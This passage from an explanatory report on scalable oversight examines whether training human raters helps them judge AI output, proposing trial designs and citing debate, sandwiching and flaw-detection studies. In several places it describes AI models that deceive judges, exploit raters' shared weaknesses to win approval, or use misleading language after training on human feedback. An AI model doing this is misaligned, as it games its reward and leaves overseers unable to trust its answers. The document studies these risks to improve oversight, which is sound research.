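A rule about lying shows how this could happen. The original proposal for AI debate told judges to penalise a debater heavily for any lie that the opponent exposed. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to do this, but the judges usually ruled against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. That is sensible most of the time, but honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In about two of the 24 wrong verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In other cases, the dishonest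 debater persuaded the judge that an honest opponent had lied. If a course taught every judge to apply the rule strictly, a dishonest debater could win by exposing a single mistake.

Training can also have the opposite effect. Suppose seven untrained judges are each right 80% of the time, but all fall for the same kind of argument, so their majority is also right 80% of the time. If a course removed this shared weakness, and each judge was still right 80% of the time but now made errors independently of the others, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Whether a course helps a jury therefore depends on which errors it removes and whether the judges share the errors that remain.

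Real judges are somewhere between these extremes. The tricks in Liu and colleagues' experiment pushed people in a common direction, so people share some weaknesses. But the push was only 8.6 points, and people who read the same debate often disagreed. There is also reason to expect a course to move everyone the same way, since people who learned signs of lying then called more statements lies.

None of these experiments randomly assigned judges to training or no training, so they cannot show which effect is larger. To get the benefits of training without the shared errors, a developer could teach different jurors different methods, such as checking every quotation or looking for points each side has left unanswered. A debater would then have to defeat several methods at once, though each juror might be less skilled than one who had learned them all.

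## How to measure whether training improves oversight

A randomised trial could show whether training makes people better overseers. Researchers have already used most parts of such a trial with forecasters, journal reviewers and people who look for fakes. A trial with overseers also has to account for models that learn from their judges.

### A trial from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether a one-day course makes raters better at spotting errors in long AI-written answers. The course has them practice on programs and medical answers, all from one model. The company could test the course with the following trial.

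1. The researchers publish their plan, including the one result that will decide whether the course worked.
2. About 300 raters each judge 20 answers, which shows how good they are at the start.
3. A computer randomly assigns half of them to the course. The others spend a day on a different course that sounds just as useful, such as one on how language models work.
4. The next day, everyone judges 20 new answers of the kind used for practice.
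5. Eight weeks later, everyone judges another 20 answers of that kind, without any reminder of the course.
6. In the same session, everyone judges 20 unfamiliar answers. Ten are about contract law, and ten are programs and medical answers from a newer model.

Training should be judged by how the two groups compare on the unfamiliar answers, since raters will mostly see unfamiliar answers in real work. If the trained raters do no better on these, researchers can use the two tests on familiar answers to tell whether the raters never learned the skill, forgot it or could not transfer it.

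The comparison group needs an alternative course because people may try harder after any training. Researchers should ask both groups how much they expect to improve. If the answers differ, the alternative was not credible enough. They should also keep the pay and the rating scale the same, because changes in these probably produced the apparent gain in self-knowledge that Rouy and colleagues could not repeat. Finally, they should test everyone they assigned, including people who left early. Otherwise the trained group will include only people motivated enough to finish the course.

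Half of the answers should be sound, unlike the papers in the *BMJ* trial, all of which had planted flaws. Ideally, each answer has a sound and a flawed version, so that both kinds cover the same topics in the same style, and each rater sees only one version. The researchers should compare the groups' discernment (d′) as well as the share of flaws they catch. If neither group leans towards flagging or approving, a rise from 70% to 75% accuracy corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.05 to 1.35.

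Raters should also have to explain what is wrong with each answer they flag, since people can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. Other people who don't know which course a rater took can then check whether the rater found the actual flaw.

Showing raters a few answers twice would also help measure their consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one collection of human ratings, identical content received scores across the whole scale. If raters contradict themselves that much, a course might improve their accuracy just by making them more consistent.

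### Known answers for hard tasks

To score the judges, researchers have to know which answers are flawed. Flaws are hardest to identify in the work where better judges would be most useful. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends starting with questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. The false answers must be plausible, and the judges must be able to check at least some facts.

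Irving and Askell also warn about "tells", clues that would not exist in real use. In a game they tried, two people argued about a picture that the judge could not see. The judge could have exposed the liar by giving each person 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI might not find this hard, so learning the trick might not help someone judge AI.

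Planted flaws can have tells too, such as a clumsy sentence where someone changed the text. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tried to avoid this by making very small changes. They used language models to turn published machine-learning papers into experiment proposals, then to add one flaw to a copy of each, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical change affected roughly 20 words in a proposal of about 1,050, or 2%. Automated checks removed pairs in which the wording gave the flaw away, leaving 1,858.

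Some of the labels are still unreliable. After people with training in computer science reviewed a sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid. If neither version is really better in the other 14%, judges can only guess on those pairs, and a true rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would look like a rise from 67.2% to 71.5%. Detecting it would take about 1,800 independent judgements per group instead of 1,250.

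The labels also show only that the original is better than the altered copy, and the original may have flaws of its own. This is fine if judges compare the two versions. But if they see one proposal at a time, someone who spots a real mistake in an original will be marked down for a false alarm.

Ebadian and colleagues tested AI models on pairs of versions, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound version about 66% of the time, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. If order also affects people's choices, researchers who always show the sound version first could mistake a habit of choosing the first option for skill.

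### Experts who label the errors

Another way to get known answers is to have experts mark the mistakes in long solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of this kind, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of subjects including surgery, American law and the invented language Lojban. Each contains both correct and flawed solutions, and nearly all the flawed ones come with a note on where the error is or what it is. A trial could train people on the programs and medical answers, then use the law questions to test whether their skill transfers.

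These datasets show why raters should have to name the flaw. When reviewing flawed medical answers, a clinician identified the same error as the expert panel only 34% of the time. On arguments about whether a program was correct, experts were good at telling whether the argument's verdict was right, but their explanations of what was wrong with the argument matched the reference explanation only about 60% of the time. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, their explanations matched 26% of the time.

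Such low figures are also a weakness of the datasets, because if experts describe the same error so differently, the person scoring a rater's explanation will often have to guess whether it counts. Some of the flaws are artificial. Recchia and colleagues asked models or experts to write them, and a model trained to win approval may make different mistakes. The errors may also be easier than those that overseers of newer models have to find, since the best models of 2025 already matched or beat individual experts on most of the datasets.

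### Sandwiching

In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then check how well they did. Like future overseers will, these people work with a model that knows more than they do, but here experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

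*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple version of this experiment. One group answered exam questions from many fields. Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Everyone could talk to a chatbot that often made mistakes, and later answered other questions without it.

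| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the chatbot alone | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On the exam questions, the chatbot closed a little over half of the gap between ordinary people and experts. Researchers could also report the effect of training as the share of this gap that it closes. A rise from 57% to 62%, for example, would close only about 15% of the gap.

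The experiment had several weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts, and they told participants the right answer after every question, feedback that overseers of advanced AI will not have. They also excluded one of the five people in each group for doing too well without the chatbot, so each result comes from only four people. The feedback seems to have taught participants very little. Their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of their work with the chatbot. But both sets of questions were varied, so this is weak evidence about a course that concentrates on one kind of error.

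Sandwiching also stops working once a model is better than every expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) suggests a partial solution. On a question that needs knowledge of several fields, a specialist in one of them may not know the right answer but can often rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options and specialists are equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. If a rater chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time, the rater is probably wrong about 30% of the time. The trial here would need nearly four times as many judgements to be as precise as one based on full answers. Real specialists will also rule out the options closest to their own field, which would bias the result.

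### Judgements that only experts can make

For some work, such as choosing which research to fund, there may be no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' preferences instead. Ten people with experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals written by a language model, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a judge scores a point for preferring the same proposal as the researcher who supplied the label. The best AI model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

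Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that a researcher had made with strong confidence after a discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues used only these judgements, and only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The test therefore covers the clearest cases and cannot measure how well anyone judges the many proposals on which experts disagree.

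The labels limit what a trial could show, even about the clear cases. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and the researchers are all equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Agreement of 77% then means each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match the labels only about that often. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they may be less accurate than this.

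The researchers also had only about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, which a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* thought too little for a considered opinion. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. More time would fix some of these problems, but *rTaste* (2026) points out that opinions of a proposal can also change once somebody carries it out. The best labels would therefore come from experiments that people have already run, with the results hidden from the judges.

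### How many people

A trial should be big enough to detect a gain that would matter, such as a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called 80% *power*) of finding a real one. The number of independent judgements per group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²

or about 1,250. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

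But judgements by the same person are not independent, since some people are better judges than others. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). If it is 0.05 and each person judges 20 answers, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 2,440 per group, or 122 people. If a fifth of them leave before the final test, the company has to start with 153 per group, which is why the trial above has about 300 raters.

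Having each person judge more answers would reduce the number of people the trial needs, but never below 63 per group. With 100 answers each, it would still need about 75 per group.

Small trials often miss real gains and overestimate the ones they find. Suppose the course really adds five points, but the company tests only 20 people per group. The trial has only about a one-in-five chance of a significant result. The measured gain has to be at least 8.6 points to be significant, so every significant result will overstate the benefit. The average significant gain would be about 11 points, more than twice the true one. If only significant results are published, readers will think the course works much better than it does. The experiment with the delivery game and the first one with the simulated spacecraft had only about ten people per group.

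A trial also needs many different answers. If all 300 raters judge the same 20 answers, the trial may show only that the course helps with those 20. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), people sided with one AI judge over another in 63% of the cases where the two disagreed. The difference from 50% was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks (p = 0.109). A trial should therefore draw each rater's answers at random from a pool of several hundred.

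### Models that have learned from the judges

Even a large trial with good labels could give the wrong result if its answers come from a model that has not adapted to its judges. Irving and Askell warn that in a debate experiment with randomly chosen debaters, the honest side might win even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. They suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often, though this might still miss a better way of lying.

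To test rater training, the company could train two copies of the same model, one on ratings from untrained people and the other on ratings from people who took the course. It would use the same number of ratings for each copy and optimize both equally hard for approval. New groups of trained and untrained raters would then judge answers from both copies, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each. The numbers in this table are invented.

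| Accuracy of raters (invented) | Model trained on untrained raters' approval | Model trained on trained raters' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained raters | 58% | 66% |
| Trained raters | 72% | 59% |

A company that tested the course only on its existing model would report the 14-point gain in the left-hand column. But the model will change once trained raters supply the data. Untrained raters correctly judge 58% of the answers from the model trained on their data, and trained raters correctly judge 59% of the answers from theirs. Almost none of the gain is left, because the course removed the weaknesses that the first copy exploited and the second copy learned to exploit others. If the bottom right figure were 69%, most of the gain would have survived.

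The company should train several copies of each kind, because copies trained on the same ratings can turn out differently by chance. It should also test them at several stages of training, since a model that isn't exploiting a weakness after a thousand steps may be doing so after ten thousand. This costs much more than an ordinary trial. A cheaper version could train the models against AI judges that imitate each group of raters, as long as people do the final judging. But the models might then learn to exploit mistakes that only the AI judges make.

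### Whether the model gets better

Raters' accuracy can also be misleading in the other direction, falling even though the model has improved. If trained raters catch all the simple errors and the model learns not to make them, the errors that remain will be harder to spot. So the company also has to measure the model, by giving both copies new tasks with known answers and counting how often each is right.

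Approval is a poor substitute for this test. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model trained on human feedback. After training, the share of its answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, but it also used more misleading language. A reward model's scores are no more reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model. The answers it picked were then no better than random picks, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more candidates to choose from.

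Finally, the company should compare the course with other uses of the same money. Suppose 100 raters make 500,000 comparisons at a dollar each, and the course costs $300 per person, including pay for the day. Training all 100 would cost $30,000, which could instead buy 30,000 more comparisons. But more comparisons would not correct a preference that most raters share, such as one for flattering answers, so a course that weakened this preference could be worth much more than the extra data.

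An AI assistant is a harder alternative for training to beat than combining several people's answers. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, combining the answers of four people without the assistant raised accuracy on the exam questions from 57% to 66%, while one person with the assistant reached 75%. On the story questions, combining four people's answers raised accuracy only from 49% to 50%. But people sometimes accepted the assistant's false claims because it sounded confident.

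The fairest comparison would give three groups of raters the same budget. One group would spend it on the course, one on extra ratings and one on an assistant, and the models trained on each group's ratings would then be tested. If the course has to be repeated for every new model or every new intake of raters, its cost should include the repetitions.
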